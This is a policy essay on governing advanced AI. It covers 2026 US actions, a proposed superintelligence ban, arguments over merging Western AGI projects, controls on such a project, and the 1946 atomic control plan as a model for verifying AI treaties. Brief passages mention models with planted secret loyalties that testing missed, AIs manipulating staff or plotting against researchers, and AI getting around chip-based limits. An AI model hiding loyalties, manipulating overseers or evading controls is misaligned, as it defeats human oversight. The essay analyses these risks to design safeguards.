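On September 29 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

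The accord might reduce racing slightly, because a company that can see its rivals hiring auditors has less reason to think they are cutting corners. But if an auditor found something alarming, nobody could use the accord to make the company stop. The companies kept nearly all their power, though Trump said he would appoint someone to watch over them.

Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force also includes Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Clayton's instructions, quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, are to write "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". "SI" is the administration's name for AI of any kind. Fortune's *Trump names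 national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations.

Planning and consultation put AI policy in the hands of a few people close to the president, led by a man who already oversees the spy agencies, but they don't slow a race. In November the Justice Department added its own task force, which targets foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who might compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force therefore protects the companies more than it restrains them. That month Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that people should watch superintelligence carefully, but that the United States opposed any strict regulation of it.

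A president can influence AI companies without any formal power over them. On November 12, 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that American AI developers use, over a scandal involving a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. On November 17 the board said it did not intend to bring him back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board had reinstated him by November 23, after Trump and Vance pressed the directors. Senate Democrats have promised to investigate why Trump intervened. An executive who owes his job to the president may find it hard to refuse him a favor, such as sending scarce chips to one developer before another.

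### For and against public ownership

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who has long covered national security, argued for nationalization in October. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and thinks its owners are far too untrustworthy to keep it. He cites a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting, under which regulators could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. He presents this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair, because a company might still have to answer in court for harms too small to get a model banned. But he has a point about who was drafting the rules. He also notes that an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and that people outside the companies can't see enough to judge whether such warnings are sincere.

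Public ownership wouldn't necessarily let the public see more. The public owned the Manhattan Project, but most people learned about it from the news about Hiroshima. Ackerman's objection to a handful of unaccountable owners is a good reason to want others to have a say, but it applies equally to a handful of officials.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and the "soft" kind, meaning equity stakes and profit-sharing. He sees the market as a process of discovery, in which companies try different ideas and customers find out which ones work. Officials who co-owned AI companies would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He says Congress can use broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone if it wants to share the wealth or prevent harm.

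Thierer's argument about innovation will not persuade people who think AI is already improving too fast. His concern about free speech is harder to dismiss, because millions of people now ask AI models about politics, and a government that owned the models could influence the answers. But he treats a 5% stake and a full takeover as versions of the same mistake, although a 5% stake would give a government little power to direct a company.

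Masnick objects to how Trump went about it. He sees the talk of dividends as cover for demanding a cut in return for leaving companies alone, and he asks how the money would reach the public and who would bear the loss if AI stocks collapsed. He also mocks investors who had called President Biden's mild, largely voluntary AI policies socialist and then kept quiet about this. Masnick goes too far when he says Trump's demand was far worse than anything a Democrat had proposed, since Sanders's bill for half the stock was already a few weeks old, although Sanders is formally an independent. But a transfer that Congress debates and votes on is different from one that a president arranges privately with companies that need his goodwill.

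Americans seem to like the idea of owning AI companies. In June, 69% of the 1,690 adults surveyed by the research firm Verasight favored forcing the companies to move half their stock into a public fund, according to *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026). Critics have objected to the question's wording, and the result is better evidence of support for sharing profits than of views on who should control the technology. *Popularist Public Ownership* (People's Policy Project, 2026) addresses control more directly. It reports that far more Democratic voters supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it, but an advocate of public ownership commissioned that poll, and it left out Republicans. Neither poll included a question about merging the companies into one project.

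### A ban before the new Congress

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau and colleagues. When the new Congress meets in January, Sanders plans to reintroduce a second bill, which he first introduced in September with Representative Greg Casar of Texas. It would ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Gioino (2026) reported on December 2, in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, that the bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Sanders will lead a different committee in January, so he can hold hearings on AI but can't make Commerce take up his bill.

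*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. AI that only matched human abilities would usually count as AGI, so the bill as summarized would ban what a centralized AGI project is meant to build. The definition also covers any AI able to plan and carry out the overthrow of the American government, so the sponsors were concerned about at least one kind of coup as well as extinction.

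Companies would also have to stop training or modifying any "advanced" system until the department had its staff and rules in place. The House version sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations of training compute, according to The Standard. That is about half of what Epoch AI's figures imply for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so the pause would cover practically every leading model. Afterwards, companies would need the department's permission to develop or release such systems, and the department could order dangerous ones disconnected or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

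Some people support the bill even though it would stop their work. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

This measure would do more than any other since 2025 to end the race among American companies. Its effect on the race with China is less certain. New federal rules often take more than a year to write, and the American lead is about seven months, so Chinese developers might catch up during the pause, although they would also have less American work to learn from. The sponsors want the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence abroad, but the pause at home would take effect whether or not either was in place.

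Other proposals are more modest. The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally* describes the first two in this table, and Lau and colleagues describe the last two.

| Proposal | Likely effect on racing | Who would gain power |
|---|---|---|
| A safety board in the Commerce Department that sees models before release (Senators Warner, Schatz and Kim) | Small, unless the board can delay a release | The executive branch |
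| Treating AI systems as products under liability law (Senators Durbin and Hawley) | Makes carelessness more expensive for every company | Injured people and the courts |
| Incident reports, and audits when AI systems help build new models (a reworked FRONTIER Act, from Representative Trahan) | Some, since rivals could see more of each other's precautions | Regulators, and states with stricter laws |
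| A permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips (a possible addition to the yearly defense bill) | None at home; may lengthen the lead over China | The executive branch, over chipmakers |

The liability proposal is unusual because it would make companies more careful without giving the president much power, since judges and juries would decide the cases one at a time. But courts act after the harm is done, which would be too late if the harm were extinction or a successful coup.

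Trump has threatened to veto any AI bill he dislikes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most Senate bills also need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, which would take four Republicans. Four might vote for an audit requirement, but probably not for a ban on superintelligence.

On December 2, Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a speech to the Senate. The declaration had no legal force, because only the president can declare a national emergency. It came after Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models for fear of losing control of them, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

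If the bill did become law, the president would nominate the head of the new department, and the pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had written its rules. The president could therefore keep every private developer idle by leaving the department's posts empty, and would have to build the regulator before AI development could resume.

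## One Western AGI project or several, and how one could be limited

None of the measures that Washington had taken by December 2026 would merge the AI companies. In an analysis that Forethought published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025, Davidson and Hadshar consider whether a merger would be wise. They use "centralization" for both merging all the Western projects and shutting down all but the leader. "Western" mostly means American here, because they see no plausible AGI developer outside the United States and China.

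They compare one project with several on racing, concentration of power, and information security, meaning the protection of model weights and research secrets from theft. They think a merger would probably reduce racing among Western developers and concentrate power, but they can't say by how much. They don't know whether it would increase or reduce racing with China or the risk of theft.

### Racing at home and with China

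A merger would remove every domestic rival, but the realistic alternative might be several projects under decent regulation, which could itself remove much of the worst racing. Companies also compete to look safe, for example by finding faults in each other's systems and publishing safety research, and a single project would not face that pressure.

Davidson and Hadshar's case against merging therefore depends on effective regulation. They thought it "pretty feasible" to regulate the harm from domestic racing, and they list the failure of regulation among the things that would change their minds. Two years later, the US government had only a voluntary review of new models and a non-binding accord, so this part of their case is now weaker.

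How intense the race with China is depends mainly on the size of the American lead. If a merger pooled the country's chips, the project might go faster and gain a longer lead, which it could use to pause at the most dangerous stage. But the lead grows only if China speeds up by less than the United States does. As an invented example, suppose that pooling brought American AGI forward by a year. If China responded by bringing its AGI forward by four months, the present lead of seven months would grow to 15. If China also gained a year, the lead would still be seven months, and everyone would have a year less for safety research.

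China might even gain more than the Americans, since it might be better at merging companies quickly. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The American government could also waste a longer lead, because it would find it hard to announce a pause if it had justified the merger by the need to beat China.

### How much power a merger would add

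Davidson and Hadshar point out that a merged project would have more power over its customers, as well as fewer rivals to expose malpractice and closer ties to the president. Competing companies have to sell their best models soon and cheaply, because otherwise a rival will. A monopoly could sell a weaker model at a high price and keep the best one for itself. When a critic on the forum LessWrong replied that people could wait a few years for the benefits of AI, Davidson and Hadshar answered that they were worried about the imbalance of power in the meantime, and what the project might do with it, not about the delay itself.

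How much merging would concentrate power depends on how much power one company would have accumulated anyway. Merging could even spread power. If separate American companies would pull so far ahead that the United States could dominate the world, a slow, bureaucratic merged project might leave China strong enough to prevent that. The authors put little weight on this scenario because it requires several uncertain things to be true at once.

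### Fewer openings, bigger target

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them, and probably the government's best protection. But it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defenses were ready. It might also employ more people than all the projects it replaced. For example, if a government project with 1,000 employees replaced three companies with 100 each, a foreign spy would have more people to try to recruit.

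One commenter on LessWrong thought several projects would clearly be worse, and illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project. With three projects and the same independent chance at each, the thief has an 87.5% chance of stealing at least one model. Even if dividing the effort lowers the chance at each project to 33%, the total is still 70%. To be as secure together as the single project, the three would each have to limit the thief's chance of success to about 21%.

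Those totals are high partly because of the assumption that the three break-ins are independent. If one agency protected all three sites with the same software and vetting, a thief who failed at one would usually fail at the others, and the total would be closer to the figure for one project. But a single flaw in the shared software could expose every company's model.

The authors replied that several projects need only be secure enough, even if a single project would be more secure. They expected that the government could bring two to five projects up to level 4, and maybe level 5, on RAND's security scale. Level 5, the highest, is for systems that could withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The authors said they weren't security experts and would change their minds if only a single project could be protected well enough.

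Another commenter objected that the comparison should hold capability fixed, because a model of a given strength is equally worth stealing whoever built it, and a single project would guard it better. If a merger produced that model sooner, the commenter argued, that would be a separate drawback. One of the authors answered that the decision to merge would itself change China's behavior, because a government that saw the United States pooling everything to build AGI would try harder to steal the result. This answer is a guess about how Chinese leaders would interpret American intentions. It is more plausible for a project announced as a way to beat China than for one announced as a safety measure, though the authors consider the second kind much less likely.

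The security case for merging AGI projects is stronger when the likely thieves are less capable than China. A merged project's stronger defenses would keep out criminal groups and poorer states even if China still got in, so a merger might limit the spread of dangerous AI without protecting the American lead.

### A tentative verdict

Forethought's analysis concludes that it is very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad, but its best guess is that it would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. The analysis suggests that a merger probably wouldn't reduce the risk of AI takeover much, since China would respond and regulation could deal with most of the domestic race.

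The verdict depends partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's. They haven't modeled the trade-off, but an invented example shows why the estimate matters. Suppose a merger would remove a fifth of the risk from misalignment and add four percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship. If the risk from misalignment starts at 8%, the merger removes 1.6 points, less than the four it adds. If that risk starts at 50%, the merger removes ten points, and even someone who thinks dictatorship is as bad as extinction should favor it.

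One commenter went further, saying that concentrated power matters only if people, not the AI, end up holding it. The authors replied that even someone much more worried about AI takeover couldn't be sure a merger would help, because it might make the race with China worse. In the example above, the merger is worthwhile at 50% only because it lowers the risk. If it raised the risk by a fifth instead, a pessimist would have more reason than an optimist to oppose it.

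The authors would also reconsider if China proved unable to respond, or if someone designed a single project that couldn't easily abuse its power. They allow that a good single project might turn out to be more achievable than a good version of several projects. But their chances are probably correlated, because a government too clumsy to regulate five companies would probably also run one project badly.

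### More chances to fail, and to succeed

The most developed objection on LessWrong is that each project that builds AGI takes a separate risk of building a misaligned one, even if nobody is in a hurry. The commenter who raised it believes that destroying humanity is easier than defending it, so one misaligned system could destroy humanity even if the others behave well. On this view, there should be few AGI projects, and they should stop after each step to check what they have built.

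Davidson replied that one good project might also make the others safer. It could find and share a way to align advanced AI, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to power-seeking systems, or show that a company can be careful and still make money. The commenter thought a shared alignment solution would have a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, compared with 30% for the evidence and 20% for the company's example, but doubted that companies would share valuable secrets with competitors.

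Both arguments are about what happens as the number of projects grows. The table assumes that each project has an independent 5% chance of building a misaligned system and a 40% chance of finding a general solution to alignment. The figures come from examples in the exchange and aren't forecasts.

| Projects | At least one builds a misaligned system | At least one finds a solution |
|---|---|---|
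| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 64% |
| 3 | 14% | 78% |
| 6 | 26% | 95% |

The second project adds 24 percentage points to the chance of a solution and about five to the chance of a misaligned system. The next four together add only 31 points to the chance of a solution and 17 to the chance of a misaligned system. A few projects might therefore be better than either one or many. In a later reply, the writer, apparently also Davidson, came to a similar conclusion for a different reason. He had become more worried about racing, and thought two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six.

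Real projects aren't independent, because they train similar models by similar methods. If they all shared the same flaw, adding projects would barely change either column. The argument also depends on how strong AI has become. Davidson thinks that one good project outweighs one bad one now and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. By then, a solution that arrived a few months after the first misaligned system might be useless.

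The two also disagreed about what "centralization" means. The commenter said that regulation strict enough to contain all these projects would amount to centralization, because one body would decide who could train what. Davidson uses the word only for a single project that does all the pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. His narrower usage is better for judging concentration of power, because a licensing office can stop companies from training AI but doesn't itself have the country's most powerful AI.

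### Would a merger slow AI down?

One commenter thought the authors had missed the most important consideration, that centralization would slow AI progress massively. The commenter cited fusion power, which many groups worked on in the 1960s before supporters of ever larger ring-shaped machines called tokamaks won most of the government money for about half a century. Other commenters blamed the slow progress on materials and electronics that didn't exist yet, so the example is weak evidence. The Manhattan Project is also a weak counterexample, because hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before it.

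A more direct reason to expect a slowdown is that a merged project has only one management, which would probably be worse than the best of several. A lab's progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which ideas to pursue and how to fix failed training runs. When several companies make these decisions differently, the best-run one can get ahead. Another commenter, however, expected a monopoly to earn more from customers and pay researchers less, which would leave more money for training.

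If a merger slowed development, safety researchers would have more time, but only while China stayed behind. An American project that lost six months to bureaucracy would have used up most of its lead and have a strong reason to hurry. Davidson and Hadshar would rather slow down deliberately at the crucial stage than have bureaucracy slow everything. A merged project might be better at slowing down deliberately. If its researchers saw early signs that an AI was plotting against them, they could stop to investigate without a domestic competitor carrying on, and anyone who wanted a pause would have fewer people to convince.

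### Is a merger coming anyway?

Some people support a merger now because they think one will happen eventually and want it to go well. The authors agree that an unavoidable merger would be worth preparing for, but they don't think a merger is unavoidable.

Training costs keep rising, which may drive some developers out, but more than one could remain. Suppose training AGI costs $100 billion and AGI brings in $250 billion. Two companies could split the market, each pay for its own training, and still make $25 billion each. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies. A leading company might still beat all its rivals once its AI did the research, but the government could prevent that by supervising its training and making it share its models. Officials will want a large role in AGI for national security reasons, and contracts and partnerships can give them one. Washington's record in 2025 and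 2026 supports that last point.

A president could still order a merger in an emergency, and nobody has settled what would follow. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions who should lead an American project and whether it would be a single effort or several distinct ones under the same management. Separate teams could check each other's models, but they would still answer to the same leadership. Outsiders may have more influence over these details than over the merger itself. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that the president and a few advisers would decide whether to centralize, while lower-level officials would work out how.

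### A project that only trains and tests

The authors say they have seen no plan that comes close to making a single project safe, and they ask what would stop it from ignoring the checks on it once it had huge power. Competition forces a company to sell good products to survive, but a monopoly would be bound to do so only by a policy, which somebody could reverse.

Forethought's analysis sketches a project with very limited duties. It would pre-train models, test their safety and do any further training this work required. It would then give the models to private companies, more than five in one version, which would adapt them and sell access. Nobody else could scale up pre-training, so Western companies would not race to build the largest model. The project could not sell services, lobby politicians or invest in the media.

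*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes something similar for a partnership between private companies, the United States and its allies. Companies could join the partnership, train smaller models of their own, or build on other developers' models. The paper denies that this would ban private developers from frontier training, but for a company that wanted to do such training alone, the effect would be nearly the same as a ban. The paper acknowledges that the partnership would concentrate power, but argues that power over AI is already highly concentrated and that control by a single company or country might be worse.

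Private companies would help enforce the ban on selling services by complaining as soon as the project took their customers. But the project's power would come from its AI systems rather than from sales. In the version with more than five companies, the project could train AI systems to do AI research, so it would have the country's best automated researchers and would decide which models to release. The companies might not know about its newest models if it didn't release them. They would have to ask the government, which would own the project, to intervene.

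### Sharing models that are nearly as good

Davidson and Hadshar suggest two rules to keep one company from getting too far ahead of the others. The leader would sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. It would also sell rival projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the "effective compute" of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more processing power. A single project would have no rival developers to sell weights to, but it could supply the companies that adapt its models.

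Of the two rules, the one on selling weights would protect outsiders better if the project's leaders changed their minds. A model that customers use over the internet runs on the project's own computers, so the project could cut everyone off within hours. Companies that had already bought weights would keep them, though this protection would weaken as the project improved its own models. If the project's effective compute grew tenfold each year, the gap would widen from tenfold to a hundredfold in a year, or in a month if automated research sped growth up to tenfold each month.

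An inspector would also have to know which model was the project's best. Processing power is fairly easy to count, but a better algorithm might exist only in a few researchers' minds or inside the AI itself.

Selling weights is the most dependable way to share power, but it is also the easiest for spies to exploit, which undermines one of the main reasons for merging. Each buyer would hold a copy of a model almost as good as the project's best, and a thief could target the buyer with the worst security. Buyers could reduce that danger by keeping the weights in government-protected data centers, but the government could then cut them off.

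### Looking for secret loyalties

The authors want reliable ways to prevent secret loyalties whether there is one project or several, but they don't describe a test. They think such loyalties would probably be easier to hide in a single project, because fewer independent experts could find them. But fierce competition between projects gives a chief executive an excuse to skip checks.

Outside testing mostly missed the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted, so inspectors would need the training data and a full training record as well as access to the finished model. A powerful project could refuse to hand over the data and record, or edit them first.

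The army and the ministries could enforce such inspections by refusing to install any system whose training their own experts hadn't traced. This would work as long as they could do without the system, and as long as the person it secretly served didn't appoint the experts. It wouldn't help against a group that kept the best AI to itself.

### A board, inspectors and the right to stop work

Hastings-Woodhouse gives the most detailed plan for controlling a government project from within. She proposes a board of technical experts that would vote on each model before and after pre-training, before anyone used it inside the project, and before it got wider access to data or computers. Approval would require a supermajority. The president would nominate the members and the Senate would confirm them, as with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has at most five members and no more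 than three from one party. Unlike that board, which can only make recommendations to the Energy Department, hers could forbid a training run.

One proposal would let any technician have a training run halted, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. A designated official would carry out the order and have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The technician might have to justify the halt within the hour, and longer pauses would need more senior approval. Staff could also challenge a decision anonymously through a representative. For emergencies, the proposal includes a message system like the one American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

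These measures would make it harder for honest leaders to overlook a danger, but would be less useful against leaders who want to keep power.

| Measure | Who would enforce it | How leaders could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Board with binding votes | Courts, under an act of Congress | Fill the seats with allies, or leave them empty |
| Technicians' right to halt training | The designated official | Replace the technicians with AI |
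| Special inspector general | Congress and the president | Dismiss the inspector |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Courts | Argue that the danger was too uncertain to count |
| Limit on how far AI speeds up research | The board | Understate the speed |
| Plan for a coup inside the project | The armed forces | Supply the armed forces' AI |

Inspectors are especially easy to remove. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in a single night, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. An AGI project could change a great deal in the months such a case takes. The law on federal contractors protects whistleblowers who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for an accident that has never happened. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore suggests protecting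 anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

She mostly leaves the concentration of power out of her report. She says little about how to handle an attempted coup within the project, beyond suggesting that it might take an emergency shutdown or military intervention. She also wants the board to judge technical safety and stay out of strategy, partly so that it doesn't gain too much power itself. But an AI that worked perfectly and obeyed only the president might be technically safe. She mentions that the board could set a limit for the risk of concentrated power, but doesn't say how to measure that risk.

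The plan does more about the dangers of racing, but she accepts that following its rules would require the project to pause, perhaps for a long time, because nobody yet knows how to make a thorough safety case for a model much more capable than today's. The project's leaders would be under the most pressure to change the rules when the rules began to constrain them.

### Controls outside the project

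Chips might provide a check on the project that doesn't depend on its goodwill. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national laboratory to develop chips that need a license to run, or that won't work together in large clusters. RAND thinks such chips are possible but may take several years, while another report she cites estimates that about 18 months of concentrated work could produce convincing prototypes. She proposes the chips for verifying treaties, but they could also restrain the project itself if an office outside the president's control issued the licenses and stopped renewing them when the project defied its board. The chips would have to be in place before the project became powerful, because an advanced AI might get around these restrictions or design chips without them.

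Other governments could also act as a check. Forethought has since proposed an international AGI project, which it expects to carry significantly less catastrophic risk than an American one. An American president can't fire a foreign partner for objecting. But the partner needs leverage, such as chips or its own copy of the weights. If it had moved all its chips to American data centers, it would have little to bargain with.

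## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States, which had the world's only atomic bombs, offered to give them up and put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted controls, but the United States would not destroy them until the controls were working. A treaty between the United States and China on AGI would raise the same question of which side must act first, and checking compliance would be harder than counting bombs.

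### Why inspection looked hopeless

In January 1946 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how the world might control atomic energy. The committee recruited five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company; Oppenheimer, from the wartime bomb project; and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. In March they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), now known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

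The consultants started from the obvious plan, in which every country would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check, but they unanimously rejected it. Making fuel for power stations and explosives for bombs requires mostly the same steps, so a country could legally build everything it needed and convert it later. An inspector who found a plutonium reactor would have to work out what its owners intended.

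The inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were inspecting, or they would not recognize a new kind of factory. By one estimate, a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists and perhaps students. The consultants doubted that able people would take such work, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". A country that suspected its neighbor of cheating would also have a reason to start a secret program.

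### An authority that owned the mines

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would do the dangerous work itself. It would control all the world's uranium and thorium, run the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do safer work under license, such as running small research reactors, or power stations whose fuel the Authority had "denatured" to make it unsuitable for bombs.

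Inspection would then be much simpler. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that alone would be a violation, a "red light", whatever their stated purpose. This would work because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The Authority's inspectors would often be its own researchers and engineers, so they would know about new methods and have a more interesting job.

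Barnard and colleagues did not expect the Authority to defend its plants, since any United Nations guard would be little more than a token. They wanted to spread the plants among several countries so that if one country seized those on its territory, others could seize theirs and would not be at a disadvantage. The plan relied more on early warning than on punishment. A country that diverted fuel from a licensed power station would need two or three years to make a few bombs.

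The consultants also worried about giving the Authority too much power. They wanted to leave as much work as possible in national and private hands, and to have a United Nations body examine the Authority's budget and conduct, as congressional committees do with American agencies. The Authority was unlikely to dominate the world's governments because any host country could evict it, but an international AGI project might become too powerful for its hosts to evict.

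Denaturing was the plan's main technical weakness. The public began asking about it almost at once, and in April Groves brought together scientists from the bomb project to assess it, according to a press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (State Department, 1946). They concluded that denaturing would help but could not provide enough safety on its own. In 1962 the United States exploded a test bomb made from plutonium of roughly the kind the consultants had hoped would be unusable. The consultants had warned that the line between safe and dangerous work would move, and wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it.

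### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. On June 14, 1946, Baruch told the delegates they were there to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He kept the proposed Authority but added swift and certain punishment for violators, which no country could veto.

The United Nations Charter gives five countries, including the Soviet Union, a veto in the Security Council. Baruch argued that a treaty was worthless if a violator could veto its own punishment. Acheson thought removing the veto would end any chance of Soviet agreement and gain nothing, because punishing a great power meant war however the Council voted. The Soviets were heavily outnumbered in the United Nations and could expect to lose any vote on whether they had cheated.

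Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls and punishments were in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months. They would discuss controls separately, and the veto would stay.

| Proposal | First cost to the United States | First cost to the Soviet Union | If the other side then backed out |
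|---|---|---|---|
| Controls first (Baruch) | Some secret knowledge | Foreign surveyors on its territory, and no bomb program of its own | The Soviets would have opened their country while the Americans still had bombs |
| Ban first (Gromyko) | All its bombs, about nine at the time | Nothing it yet had | The Americans would have disarmed without being able to see what the Soviets were building |

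On December 30, 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Creating the Authority still required approval from the Security Council, where the Soviets had a veto. Five days before the vote, Soviet scientists had started up their first reactor, in Moscow.

In 1947 the Soviets offered periodic inspections of declared plants, which the Western countries considered inadequate for much the same reasons as the consultants had. In 1948 the Soviets proposed that a ban on atomic weapons and a control treaty take effect together. The Soviet bomb test of August 1949 ended any realistic hope of a deal, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

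### Was agreement ever possible?

The consultants knew that the order of events mattered, so they proposed sharing knowledge and transferring plants in stages. But Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not commit the United States to stop making bombs at any particular time. The consultants said that if the plan collapsed partway, the United States would still be in a favorable position. This advantage reassured Americans, but it was what the Soviets objected to.

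Neither government could have taken back its main concession, which made it harder to build trust through small steps. The United States would have shared atomic knowledge with Soviet physicists, and the committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a five-year bomb program by as much as a year. The Soviets would have revealed the location of mines and factories to foreign surveyors, which could have helped American bomber crews find targets.

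Several historians think no wording of the plan would have led to agreement. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither government was prepared to take the risks the other required. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concluded that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had approached him during the war. The timing supports this view, since Stalin had ordered an all-out program in August 1945 and construction at Mayak began a month before Baruch spoke. During the talks, the Americans tested two bombs at Bikini and passed a law that tightened secrecy. Baruch's terms probably made agreement even less likely, but a more tactful offer would have met the same obstacles.

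Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International control of powerful technology*, draw broader lessons from the years 1944 to 1951. They find that radical schemes for control can win wide support when a technology threatens human existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". Public opinion can push governments toward cooperation, but it is poorly informed and easy to manipulate. Technical experts matter, but they need political skill. Oppenheimer and his colleagues produced a careful plan in seven weeks, but Baruch then rewrote its most sensitive part. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that cooperation can be risky, which is easy to forget when the alternative is an arms race.

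Another possible lesson is to pursue a more modest goal than a monopoly. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments founded in 1957, relies on the kind of inspection that the consultants thought could not work alone. It has had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret program in the 1980s alongside plants that the agency inspected, and North Korea left the treaty banning the spread of nuclear weapons and tested a bomb in 2006. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so inspection has done better than the consultants feared. However, inspection has mostly applied to countries that had already decided against building bombs, while the leading nuclear powers kept theirs. The agency's record is therefore weak evidence of whether two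 rivals at the front of a race could rely on inspectors.

### What inspectors could check in AI

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. A few factories, mostly in Taiwan, make nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Governments could register each chip at the factory and later inspect a random sample to see whether the chips were where their owners claimed.

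The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a more ambitious scheme in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would rerun short stretches of the training to check whether the developer's records were accurate. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's registered chips, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been used in it.

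That calculation assumes nobody can forge the snapshots and every chip is on the register. Companies have already sold millions of unregistered chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the United States lets China buy nothing better than Nvidia's H200, but China is ordering few of them while it tries to build its own chips. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. As they catch up, a register would increasingly depend on inspectors inside Chinese factories.

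Satellites can spot the largest data centers, but smaller ones are easier to hide. By rough arithmetic, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in three months would take about 320,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and 450 megawatts, enough power for more than 300,000 American homes. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the House version of the bill to ban superintelligence, would take about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial building could house. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today could be trained in such a building in a little over four years.

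A treaty could follow the consultants' approach by banning unregistered computing clusters above a certain size, whatever their use, so that inspectors would not have to tell forbidden training from permitted work in the same building. Governments would have to register every such cluster and accept monitoring there, and the discovery of an unregistered one would be a warning sign. This was easier to propose for uranium in 1946, when the civilian industry barely existed, than it is for data centers that millions of people use every day.

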